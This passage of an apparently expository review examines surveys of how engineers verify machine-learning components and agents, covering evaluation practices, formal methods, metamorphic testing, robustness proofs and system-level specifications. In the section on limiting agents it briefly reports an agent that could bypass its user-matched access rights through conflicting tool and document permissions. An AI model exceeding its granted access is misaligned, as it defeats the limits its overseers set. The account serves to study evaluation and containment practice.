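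They also found much more agreement about what the difficulties are than about how to overcome them. Many of the complaints, they add, would be familiar to any software engineer; vague requirements from customers, for example, were a problem long before machine learning. They suspect that machine learning makes such problems worse, but their method does not allow a direct comparison with conventional projects.

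### Evaluation and monitoring in 2022

Kalinowski's team collected figures on these themes in a survey that drew 188 responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. More came from Brazil and Turkey than from any other country. The respondents are a convenience sample, like those in nearly every other survey here.

Of 157 answers about problems in evaluating models, 41% concerned the choice of metrics and 20% the interpretation of results. A team that picks an unsuitable metric can test thoroughly and still learn little about whether its product works. The animal detector, for example, had high accuracy even though most of its alarms were false.

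Monitoring could catch some of what such a test misses, but Kalinowski and colleagues found that teams monitored fewer than 40% of their production models. More than 70% of respondents worked without MLOps, a set of practices for automating how models are deployed, monitored and retrained. Teams would therefore learn of a decline in the quality of most of these models only if a user noticed it. This fits the 15 papers in Nahar's collection that describe monitoring as an afterthought, and it suggests that the problem was at least partly that teams did not use existing methods.

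### How teams checked agents in 2025

The surveys so far mostly concern models that give one answer to one input. An agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes several steps using software tools. For example, it may search a company's records, compare what it finds with a policy and draft a decision. A mistake at any step can make the result wrong.

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied how teams build and check agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six running a pilot. They also received 306 responses to an online survey advertised through events and a course at the University of California, Berkeley, an industry meetup and social media. Their main results rest on the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use. This excludes teams that gave up because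 they could not make an agent reliable enough, so the study shows how successful teams cope but not how often the difficulty of checking stops a project.

All the survey questions were optional, and only 31 of the 86 respondents answered the one about evaluation methods. They could name more than one. Twenty-three (74%) had people check the agent's outputs, 16 (52%) used a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, and 13 (42%) used rule-based checks. Based on the paper's figures for overlap, 12 of the 16 teams with a model judge also used human checking. With so few answers, each team accounts for about three percentage points.

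The 74% is the share of teams that use any human checking, and some of them may inspect only a small part of what their agents produce. Human checking includes domain experts reviewing outputs before release, operators approving an action before the agent carries it out, and end users noticing that an answer is wrong.

In the interviews, every team that used a model judge combined it with human review. The judge gives each response a confidence score. An expert reviews the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores. Without the sample, nobody would see the errors that the judge passed with high confidence.

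### Why so few teams had a benchmark

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B testing (giving different users different versions and comparing the results). The other five built their own benchmarks. One started from scratch and paid for expert labels, while four adapted existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets.

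The interviewees' reasons were mostly practical. Regulated fields had no public data to build on, and two teams had spent months collecting and labelling examples. One voice-agent team connects each customer's agent to that customer's tools and adapts the dialogue to the local market, so a benchmark made for one customer would be of little use for the next.

Many tasks also give no quick sign of success or failure. Teams whose agents write code can compile the program and run its tests, so they improve their agents faster. But a team in health insurance has an agent that helps clinicians prepare requests for an insurer's approval, and a mistake shows up only much later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. Customer support, personnel work and regulatory compliance pose a similar problem, because a rule can check the format of an answer but not whether the advice is sound.

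Pan and colleagues found that teams in quite different fields had arrived at the same method. They begin with a small set of questions and trusted answers, collect the questions users ask, and have experts add to the set over time. Ishikawa and Tokumoto recommended a similar experimental approach in 2019, arguing that teams would have to settle the quality of a learned component through repeated trials involving its users.

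Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the same job, and 26% said that no meaningful comparison existed. When an agent replaces a process that involved staff, old software and paper documents, the team may have no record of how often the old process went wrong.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Teams that can't establish in advance that an agent will behave correctly can still limit the harm its mistakes cause. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had their agents follow a predefined workflow. The health-insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to carry out each task but cannot change the order or add tasks.

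In the survey, 68% of the 60 respondents who answered said that their agent ran at most about ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewees attributed such limits to the difficulty of the problems, response time, and the fact that an agent may plan differently each time it runs. Research prototypes in the survey ran many more steps. These figures are from 2025, when teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and teams with newer models may well have relaxed the limits.

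Some teams also restrict what their agents can access or change. Six teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's computer systems and writes a report with a plan of action, which an engineer carries out or rejects. Three teams run their agents in a sandbox, a copy of the real environment in which mistakes do no damage. One of these agents rewrites old code there and merges it only after the software has passed its tests. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could bypass those limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

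The developers of the runway-sign network in aviation also relied on architectural mitigation. The agent teams seem to have reached the same solution without a standard that required it, which suggests that it follows from the nature of learned components. This approach makes agents less useful, since an agent that may only write reports leaves most of the work to people.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the greatest challenge in developing agents. Their survey gives this limited support. Respondents ranked five broad categories, and 11 of the 29 who answered (38%) put "core technical performance" first. That category covers scalability, speed and computing costs as well as reliability, while testing and validation belong to a separate one. The interviews support the conclusion better. Seven of the 20 teams described gaps in their evaluation that forced them to depend on expert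 review, and five described errors that became more frequent as tasks grew more complex.

### Twenty-seven companies at the turn of 2026

A smaller survey, reported in *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), asked companies whether they could tell if their products were getting better. Of the 50 companies invited, all connected with one start-up accelerator, 27 took part between December 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen were in the early stages of selling a product, six had deployed one at scale, and eight were still testing a concept or running an internal pilot.

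Lu's team asked companies whether, after each change to the model or the prompt, they were confident that the new version was better. Seventeen companies (63%) reported low confidence, two had none, seven (26%) were highly confident, and one said it did not yet update often enough for the question to apply. The published categories include a cause for each level of confidence, such as "established evaluation systems" for high confidence and "lacking reliable evaluation mechanisms" for low confidence. If respondents saw the options in that form, a company with good tests but low confidence had no suitable answer, and the result can't show that poor evaluation causes low confidence.

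Only three of the 27 companies (11%) reported having structured test sets with an automated pipeline to run them. Nine relied on a handful of "golden samples" that someone inspected by hand, and seven had no explicit criteria. Six, mostly larger companies, compared versions through A/B tests with users. In 19 companies, developers did the testing alongside their other work, and three companies waited for users to report problems after release.

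The companies' doubts were probably justified. Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies and ran the same models inside several commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one product and 53 in another, although only the software around the model differed. A company that changes its prompts or tools could raise or lower its agent's performance by a similar amount, and a few golden samples would not reliably reveal the change.

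Sixteen companies named unstable or inconsistent output as a core technical challenge, 14 named failure to follow instructions in complex situations, and 11 named factual errors. When asked in their own words what they needed, companies mostly described platforms for automated evaluation, followed by objective standards. Lu and colleagues were developing a framework for automated evaluation and cite the survey as a reason for building it, so they had an interest in finding such a need. The survey also covered only young companies, many of which have few people to spare for testing.

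### Old difficulties and new working methods

People in every one of these groups reported lacking an agreed standard for a good output. The Japanese respondents picked this problem from a list, participants in Nahar's 19 papers often raised it in interviews, and seven of the accelerator's companies admitted to having no criteria. This agreement across different ways of asking is more persuasive than any of the percentages, which come from different questions and can't show a trend. It also suggests that certification rules don't create the problem, because hardly any of these teams had to satisfy a certifier. Rules written for conventional code may still add to the burden in cars and aircraft.

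Security has also remained a secondary concern. Few of the Japanese respondents considered it important in their projects, and the teams Pan interviewed still put the quality of outputs first, even though 69% of the agents in the survey retrieve confidential or sensitive data. Several teams expected their restrictions on the agent to make it secure as well. That may be enough while an agent only reads internal records for an employee, but the restrictions protect less well when the agent deals with outsiders, who may try to manipulate it.

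The greatest change is that teams control less of the component. In 2018 engineers typically trained their own models, so they could inspect the training data and decide when to retrain. Of Pan's 20 teams, 14 used a language model unmodified, and 17 used models whose weights the supplier does not release. Such teams can't examine the data or the training, and they must check their product again whenever the supplier issues a new version, even if their own code has not changed. Interviewees said that a newer and generally better model could break an agent built around the old one, so some teams kept old models running alongside new ones.

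With agents, people now do much of the checking while the system is running. Car engineers try to gather enough evidence from simulators and test tracks before release, whereas many agent teams release a restricted product and have someone approve its proposals. There is usually time for this approval, since 66% of survey respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer. An animal detector in a car, however, has to act before the car reaches the animal, which leaves no time for an engineer to review its output.

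## Do the surveys show an urgent need for new methods?

Practitioner surveys often serve as the first step in a case for new research. Lu's team, for example, cited its survey of 27 companies as a reason for building an evaluation framework. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Practitioners find it hard to verify machine-learning components.
2. The existing methods are not good enough.
3. Components that nobody has verified properly can cause serious harm.
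4. So engineers urgently need better methods.

The surveys are good evidence that verifying machine-learning components is difficult. They are much weaker evidence that existing methods fall short, and they contain almost nothing about harm. The conclusion that new methods are urgently needed also depends on assumptions that no survey has examined.

### What practitioners can and cannot testify to

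A survey is the right way to find out whether practitioners struggle to verify learned components, because they know their own difficulties best. But it can't show that these components are harder to verify than ordinary software unless it also covers ordinary software, and few of these surveys do.

An engineer can also report that a method failed on a particular component, but not whether an unfamiliar method would have worked. To show that no adequate method exists, researchers have to search the literature and try the proposed methods on realistic components. Borg and colleagues found five kinds of proposed solution in the literature, including proof, test design and probabilistic methods. The open question in 2017 was therefore whether these proposals worked, and researchers could not answer it with a questionnaire.

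Evidence of harm has to come from accident records and hazard analysis. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues mention an autonomous car that mistook a white truck for a cloud, another that missed pedestrians, and Tesla's recall of 362,758 vehicles because its driver-assistance software might cause crashes. These cases show that driving software can be dangerous, but not that engineers lacked a suitable verification method. A manufacturer may have had one and not used it, or may have known about a weakness and relied on the driver to compensate.

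The same researchers conclude from their survey that industry had successfully developed safety-critical systems with substantial autonomy. Of 32 respondents, nine had found bugs specific to the autonomous functions and 15 had not. Neither result shows how often these systems hurt anyone, and most of the components did not use machine learning.

Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows only if new methods would reduce harm more than the alternatives. Companies could instead train engineers in existing methods, restrict what a component may do, or postpone its release. Many teams building agents have chosen to restrict what their agents may do. Urgency also depends on how quickly companies deploy these components and how long the research would take, and none of the surveys measured either.

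### Four claims behind one complaint

An engineer who complains about verification may mean that the work is hard, that the organisation is unprepared for it, that no adequate method exists, or that nobody uses the existing methods. Each claim needs a different survey question and suggests a different remedy.

| Claim | A question that would measure it | Closest existing evidence | Remedy if true |
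|---|---|---|---|
| Verification is hard | How much effort did verifying this component take, compared with a hand-written one? | 29 of 49 respondents to the 2017 Swedish questionnaire | More time and staff |
| Organisations are unprepared | Do you have the people, data and procedures to verify such a component? | 10 of the same 49 thought they were well prepared | Hiring, planning, training |
| No adequate method exists | Which methods did you try, and what could each one not establish? | 40% of the Japanese respondents said the usual thinking hardly applied to testing | New research |
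| Methods exist but are not used | Which of these methods do you know, which have you used, and why not the others? | Teams in the 2022 survey monitored fewer than 40% of their production models | Better tools, training, incentives |

The wording of a survey question often differs from the claim people draw from it. Borg's respondents judged whether verification was "recognized as a particularly challenging area in my organization", so an engineer who struggled with it at a company that hadn't noticed the problem should have disagreed. When asked whether their organisation was prepared, respondents gave a median answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at least 25 of the 49 disagreed. This is fairly strong evidence of unpreparedness, but a company may be unprepared simply because it has hired nobody for the work.

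Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% of agent teams "depend primarily on human evaluation". Their questionnaire asked respondents to tick every method that gave them confidence in their system's outputs. A team that ticked expert review and five automated checks would count towards the 74%, as would a team whose only manual check was red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. The figure therefore doesn't show that these teams relied primarily on human evaluation or that they lacked an alternative.

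### How much chance could change the figures

Suppose Borg's 49 respondents had been a random sample of engineers in safety-critical industries. Another random 49 would have answered somewhat differently. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the share in the whole profession, calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 samples. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, contains every possible true share p for which

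|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a sample's share typically lies from the true one. Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 29 of 49, p̂ is 0.592 and the formula becomes (0.592 + 0.039 ± 0.143) / 1.078, which gives about 45% and 72%.

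| Result | Observed share | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation finds verification particularly challenging (29 of 49) | 59% | 45–72% |
| Organisation is well prepared (10 of 49) | 20% | 11–34% |
| Agent team uses human checking (23 of 31) | 74% | 57–86% |

The Swedish result on difficulty therefore does not rule out that only a minority of the profession has the problem. The result on preparedness is firmer, since even the upper end of the range is only about a third.

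These intervals still understate the uncertainty, because they cover only random sampling error. In a convenience sample, engineers who never see the invitation have no chance of taking part, and recruiting more people in the same way doesn't fix this. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, report 216 responses to a survey on formal methods. They estimate that their advertisements reached up to 20,000 people and that 1 to 2% responded, and they acknowledge that they could not ensure random sampling. Pan's team calculated its own intervals by repeatedly resampling the answers it had, which can't show how people who didn't respond would have answered.

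The formula also assumes that answers are independent, which they aren't when colleagues describe the same employer. In an older *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, 18 of 31 respondents said that their organisation's use of formal methods had increased over five years. But the survey covered only about nine organisations, six of which had seen growth, so the effective sample for this question is closer to nine than to 31.

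### Who answered and who did not

Recruiting through research networks attracts people who already care about the subject. Borg's team invited contacts of a project on verifying neural networks, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised in groups devoted to safety standards and formal methods. Engineers who consider verification routine have little reason to respond. These samples probably overstate how much the profession worries about verification and how widely it uses advanced methods. Of the 216 respondents to the formal-methods survey, 180 had applied such methods, a share very unlikely to be typical of software engineers.

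People who skip late questions may distort the results more than chance does. Of the 110 people eligible for Goseva-Popstojanova's survey, 32 answered the question about verifying autonomous functions, and 18 of them had done so. The true share among the 110 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 78 had, to 87%, if all of them had. In Pan's survey, respondents reached the question about evaluation only after being told that the core questions were over and that they could continue if they wished. The same calculation for the 86 deployed agents gives a range of 27% to 91%, much wider than the Wilson interval. The extremes are unlikely, but both surveys probably overstate how much checking takes place, because people with verification to describe are more likely to continue.

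It is less clear whether respondents' limited knowledge of machine learning makes the surveys overstate or understate the need for new methods. None of Borg's respondents claimed to be an expert, and engineers who don't know the available methods will tend to exaggerate the lack of them. They may also underestimate problems that become visible only with experience, as the specialists' higher ratings for transparency and state-space explosion suggest. Specialists are also biased, since respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to consider it more important to their organisation (a rank correlation of 0.53).

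Surveys with fixed lists of answers tend to exaggerate the problems that researchers already study and to miss organisational ones, because respondents can rate only what the researchers list. All seven of Borg's challenges received a median rating of 4 or 5, as one would expect from a list of recognised problems. In free-text comments, respondents added uncertain sensor data and the knowledge gap between industry and regulators, but the other respondents could not rate these. Gleirscher and Marmsoler listed seven obstacles to formal methods, and several respondents added a lack of resources, poor fit with existing processes and a lack of evidence for the benefits.

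Goseva-Popstojanova's survey was published in 2025, but its answers were collected in 2019. The researchers note that guidelines and standards for autonomous systems came out several years after the answers were collected, so the results probably overstate today's lack of guidance. Verification may also be harder now than the results suggest, because more components rely on machine learning.

### Whether the surveys confirm one another

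A defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't depend on any single survey. Swedish car engineers, Japanese software developers and American agent builders answered different questions in different years, and all described verification as difficult. If the surveys were independent, they would be unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

The surveys are less independent than they look. Borg's literature review started from a set of papers that included a US Air Force report describing state-space explosion as an enduring problem. State-space explosion then became one of the seven challenges on the questionnaire, respondents rated it important, and the researchers concluded that their findings corroborated the Air Force's work. Part of that agreement arose because the report had helped shape the review. Johann Schumann, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, co-wrote several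 of the papers in the Swedish review and later Goseva-Popstojanova's survey. Nahar's team pooled 50 earlier studies, which may include some of the other surveys, so treating its result as separate evidence could count the same answers twice. Almost all the samples are also biased towards people interested in the subject, and more samples of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

These objections don't explain all of the agreement. All 20 of Pan's teams had put an agent into use, yet seven still described gaps in their evaluation. Many of the complaints Nahar's team collected came from interviews, where people can raise problems that aren't on a preset list. Interest in the subject doesn't easily explain why such different groups have trouble deciding what counts as a good output.

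But this agreement is about difficulty, and the surveys provide too little evidence to establish that no adequate method exists. That evidence comes mainly from the Japanese answers, which allowed for ideas that researchers had already proposed; from about six people in Zheng's survey; and from replies to a question in which Liao's team presupposed that the methods had failed.

### Why engineers leave formal methods unused

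Formal methods for conventional software have existed for decades, so they show what can happen after researchers invent a method. In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, which ran from August 2017 to March 2019, respondents rated scalability (whether a method can handle large and varied systems) as the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Respondents who planned to use formal methods less in future most often blamed the tools.

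Respondents used formal methods mainly out of private interest, and regulators played only a minor role. Gleirscher and Marmsoler note that safety standards did not formally require the methods even at the highest levels. When neither a standard nor a customer requires a method, its use depends on enthusiasts. Still, respondents intended to use formal methods more in every named field of application, which suggests that those who knew the methods found them useful, though not easy.

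Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, put a similar question to 170 hand-picked experts, of whom 130 replied. The experts could tick up to 12 factors that limited industrial adoption:

- 71.5% said that engineers lacked training;
- 66.9% said that academic tools had limitations and no professional maintenance;
- 66.9% said that formal methods did not fit properly into the industrial design process;
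- 62.3% said that developers were reluctant to change how they worked.

Only 13.1% of the experts said that other approaches to software quality worked better. But they had built their careers on formal methods, so they had reasons to blame training and habits. A manager who had tried proof and returned to testing might have answered differently. The experts were more cautious about whether the methods were ready for extensive industrial use, with 67.7% saying they were ready only to a limited extent and 26.9% giving an unqualified yes.

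*Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) gives a newer and more detailed account, based on interviews with 30 people who prove that programs meet their specifications. It analyses 29 of the interviews. Most discussed industrial projects, although 21 of the interviewees worked in academia or the public sector and 17 had helped develop tools they used. Nineteen of the 29 said that the work demands a lot of expertise. Ten raised its cost as a barrier, and one of them called it "ridiculously expensive". People who build such tools have reason to praise them, so their complaints about cost are credible.

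Twelve interviewees also described difficulty maintaining proofs, because a small change to a program can break them. Gleirscher and Marmsoler's respondents had rated maintainability the least difficult of the seven obstacles. The two results are compatible because the earlier survey covered many kinds of formal method, and users of theorem proving were among those who most often found maintenance tough. The problem matters for machine learning too, because retraining a network changes its weights, so an old proof may no longer hold.

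Companies can overcome these barriers. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) reports that industrial use of TLA+, a language for modelling and checking system designs, has surged since 2015, especially among cloud-computing companies. They use it mainly in early design and debugging. Although the review relies on published cases, and companies rarely publish their failures, it shows that large firms will adopt a formal method when it suits their work.

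AI may also reduce the work that proofs require. Eight of Brugger's interviewees hoped that it would help write specifications and proofs. *SoK* (2026) reviews security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. It reports that AI makes it easier to prove software correct but does not ensure that the specification expresses what people want. The practitioners surveyed for it rated some tools as helpful but still faced practical barriers, including the effort of integrating them and writing specifications.

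For conventional software, much of the problem is that engineers don't use methods that already exist, and training and better tools would help. This explanation applies only partly to learned components. Eleven of Brugger's 29 interviewees said proof is feasible only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. Engineers can state precisely how a program should sort a list, but training and better tools would not give them a complete specification for the animal detector.

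## Deciding what correct behaviour is

According to Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise statement of the property to check. Testers also need a standard of correctness, but it can be as limited as the correct output for a single input.

Learned components usually lack a specification of correct behaviour. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that engineers use machine learning because they cannot specify clear requirements. For some neural networks, a specification is easy to write. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the example of a network that computes the maximum of its inputs, where the correct output is always the largest input. But a programmer could turn that rule directly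 into code, so there is little reason to train a network for the job.

Suppose a team writes the requirement "Report an animal if and only if the image shows a large animal." The team then has to decide whether a moose counts when only its antlers show above a snowbank, or when it is so far away that it is six pixels high. Even if everyone agrees on such cases, the network receives only pixel values, and nobody has a formula for determining from those values whether an image shows a large animal.

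### The test-oracle problem

A tester needs only a test oracle that gives a verdict on each image tested, not a rule for all images. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". To judge that answer, the tester must know that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. For most real programs, the right answers are not known in advance and take a lot of work to determine. The difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge outputs is called the test-oracle problem.

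People may also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that every program has one true oracle, because engineers and users can expect different things. For example, one engineer may want an alarm for a moose behind a roadside fence, while another may consider that a false alarm.

The usual remedy is to have people label each test image with the right answer. The tests are then only as reliable as the labels. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a picture of a bucket of oranges, which one person might label "bucket" and another "oranges".

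Testers can avoid labelling images by giving the same image to two detectors and looking for disagreements, which is called differential testing. If one detector reports a moose and the other an empty road, at least one is wrong or the image is ambiguous. Seca describes research that used such disagreements to find unclear labels. As with redundant detectors in a car, the value of the comparison depends on how independent the two detectors are. Mughal and Bilal rank references by independence, with a separately developed program as the strongest and several programs written by the same language model as the weakest.

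### Metamorphic testing

A tester who doesn't know the right answer for an image may still know how the answer should change when the image changes. A rule describing that change is called a metamorphic relation, and checking whether it holds is metamorphic testing. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (Spieker and Gotlieb, 2019) applies this method to an object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds. If a tester flips the image left to right, the boxes should flip too.

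Suppose the animal detector receives an image 1,000 pixels wide and draws a box from 100 to 300 pixels from the left edge. Mirroring moves a point at distance a from the left edge to 1,000 − a, so the new box should run from 700 to 900, at the same height. In general, for an image x,

detect(mirror(x)) = mirror(detect(x)).

Requiring the boxes to match exactly is too strict, so testers divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the new box runs from 710 to 910, the boxes share 190 pixels of width out of 210, which gives 0.90. A tester might accept any score above 0.5.

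This test can catch a detector that detects animals on only one side of the road. If nearly all the training images showed moose on the right, the detector may find a moose there and miss the same moose in the mirrored image. The detector then fails the test, even though nobody has labelled either image. But a detector that cannot recognise kangaroos passes, because it reports nothing in either image, and so does one that classifies every haystack as a moose.

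Spieker and Gotlieb tried seven transformations on an image classifier with 10,000 test images. Mirroring the images from left to right broke the relation for about 3% of them, probably because the training data already contained objects facing both ways. Turning them upside down broke it for 51%, including 92% of the horses. These failures matter little for an animal detector on a road camera, which will hardly ever see an upside-down horse. Testers have to justify each relation as a real requirement before they count its violations as faults.

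Even mirroring an image can change what a detector should report. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* (2024) notes that it makes the word "Slow" painted on a road unreadable, so a detector of road markings would need a different relation. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) inserts an extra object into a picture and requires the detector to find everything it found before. For example, if the detector found a moose, it should still find it after a parked car is added at the roadside, unless the car covers the moose.

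### Writing requirements for a learned component

Engineers can still write useful requirements for a component that they cannot fully specify. The examples below use invented figures.

| Kind of requirement | Example for the animal detector |
|---|---|
| Performance target | Detect 99% of large animals within 80 metres, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres |
| Data requirement | Take at least 40% of test images at night |
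| Operational design domain | Work on rural roads at up to 100 km/h, but not in thick fog |
| Conditional rule | If a large animal is in the lane within 60 metres, do not accelerate |
| Formal property | Give the same answer when no pixel changes by more than a stated amount |

Performance targets mean little without data requirements, because a detector could reach 99% when tested only on sunny photographs. Kuwajima and colleagues criticise the usual practice of splitting one dataset into training and test images, since nobody knows how closely the test images resemble real use. They propose treating the description of the test data as the component's requirements. In their example, 40% of the data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights.

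The operational design domain sets the conditions under which the targets apply. *CUBICS* (2026) divides this domain into situations, such as rain with high wind, and gives each component a contract whose guarantees depend on the situation. An animal detector could then have a weaker guarantee in rain than in dry weather, but the car still has to detect which situation it is in.

Conditional rules let engineers state part of the correct behaviour. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely and derives a narrower rule that the component shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. Ten metres is closer than the law allows, and the rule does not require braking, so any component that breaks the rule also breaks the law.

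The researchers then label training images with terms such as "in the same lane" and use them to adapt an image generator. The generator produces new road scenes that fit the condition, and a simple check on the component's output shows whether it accelerated. Engineers therefore don't have to define "in the same lane" in pixels. But because the generator learned the phrase from examples, it can produce a scene that doesn't fit the condition. The test would then report a false fault.

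Engineers also have to decide how much disturbance a component should tolerate. Hu and colleagues base the limit on human vision. They showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and measured how far they could distort the images before people recognised cars significantly less well. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on a scale of visual change from 0 to 1. A component meets the requirement if it is at least as accurate on images distorted up to that limit as on the originals.

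This gives engineers a justified number where they would otherwise have to guess. But the requirement only measures performance relative to the original images. In the researchers' small example, a network passes even though it correctly classifies only a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones. Engineers therefore also need an absolute performance target.

### Local robustness and its limits

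Among formal properties, researchers have concentrated on local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an image x if

for all x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) = f(x).

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer, and distance often means the largest change to any single pixel value. If ε is 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the classifier must give the same answer for every image whose pixels all lie within 0.02 of the original's. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) says local robustness is popular because it remains well defined for images and text, where writing down what the model should do is often impractical or impossible. Verification tools can sometimes prove that it holds.

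The formula compares the classifier's outputs only with each other, so a classifier can satisfy it and still be wrong. If the detector reports an empty road for an image of a moose and is locally robust at that image, it makes the same mistake for every similar image. A detector that always reports an empty road is locally robust at every image, for any ε.

The right answer can also change within the distance ε. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was proved to keep giving the correct original label for 87% of test images, as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. The researchers then altered images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. On the images altered by hand, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time, about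 as often as guessing among ten digits. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even where that label was no longer correct.

Choosing a smaller ε avoids this problem, but the classifier can still fail on larger changes that don't matter to people, such as a different background. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Under a perfect measure, every moose image would be closer to all other moose images than to any image without a moose. Engineers could then classify a new image without the network, by finding the nearest labelled example.

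Local robustness also covers few inputs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) reports that the regions researchers can verify around known images are usually too small to contain test images. It proposes defining regions by which neurons are active, and such regions covered 84% of the data for handwritten digits. However, these patterns come from the network being verified, so the network that treated snow as evidence of a bear, for example, might produce its "bear" pattern for a dog in the snow.

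### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally specify an object-recognition component, but argue that this may be unnecessary if engineers specify the whole system instead. For example, engineers could require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement does not refer to machine learning or animals, and whether the car has recognised a moose or a cow hardly matters for braking.

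Formal methods usually treat a property as true or false, whereas machine learning uses costs and rewards that vary by degree. Seshia and colleagues identify this mismatch as a second difficulty and recommend specifications that measure how well a system meets a requirement. If the minimum distance is 2 metres, a car that stops 5 metres away has a margin of 3 metres, and one that stops 1.5 metres away has a margin of −0.5 metres. A test program can then search for scenes that reduce the margin.

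Engineers still need something to check the component against. Seshia and colleagues consider a "likely specification" sufficient for this. Software could infer one from examples of the component's behaviour, but the specification may have the same gaps as the examples.

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, with Seshia among them, work out the system-level approach for a car that must brake behind another vehicle. They split the requirement into three contracts:

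- the perception system estimates the distance to within a stated error;
- the controller brakes fully when the estimate falls below a danger threshold;
- full braking reduces the speed by a stated amount.

The perception system takes the median of three estimates, from a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera component. The manufacturers guarantee the accuracy of the radar if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and of the laser if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three estimates are within the permitted error, so the median is too, regardless of the camera component's estimate. Engineers can prove that the median is accurate in this case and focus their tests on the remaining conditions.

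*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a "perception contract", which sets out how wrong the camera's estimate may be in each situation without making the car unsafe. While the car is driving, the software works backwards from the estimate to the situations that could have produced it, and acts on the most dangerous one. In simulated cruise control, this made 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 may have failed because the contract was learned from data and did not always hold.

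These results support the idea that a learned component can be useful without a full specification. However, both examples concern the distance to a vehicle ahead, which engineers can measure. An animal detector must also avoid needless braking. A car that stops for every plastic bag still keeps its distance from all objects, so engineers have to rule out this behaviour by stating which objects justify braking, which brings back part of the recognition problem.

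### Requirements that fall behind

Even written requirements can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied how this happens in the car industry. "Requirements debt" is their term for incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate and cause extra work later. Between March and June 2025 they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each. The abstract mentions 13 companies, but the list of interviewees names only 11.

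Saeeda and Abraham describe several ways the debt builds up. When a team retrains a model, its behaviour can move away from the written requirements, which they call semantic drift. New versions may also arrive faster than anyone can check them. A new camera or laser sensor changes the resolution or range on which other requirements were based, and the team may not update all of them. When a system starts to predict where objects will move, people may expect a certain accuracy or reaction time without writing it down. One interviewee added that safety tests that were once the same across Europe now differ by country, so teams must maintain several sets of requirements.

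The interviews make these mechanisms plausible but don't measure how common or harmful they are. The researchers asked about changing requirements and connected the answers to the theory of debt afterwards. Several published quotations describe new technology and don't mention neglected documents.

For the animal detector, semantic drift could occur if the team retrained it for cities but kept a requirement written for moose on rural roads. The detector might then pass every test derived from that requirement even though nobody had decided how it should respond to a large dog on a lead. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and updating requirements together with the data and the model.

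## Testing, simulation and statistical evidence

Testing can prove that a component can fail, but not that it will handle inputs engineers haven't tested. Camera images vary so much that engineers will only ever test a negligible fraction of them.

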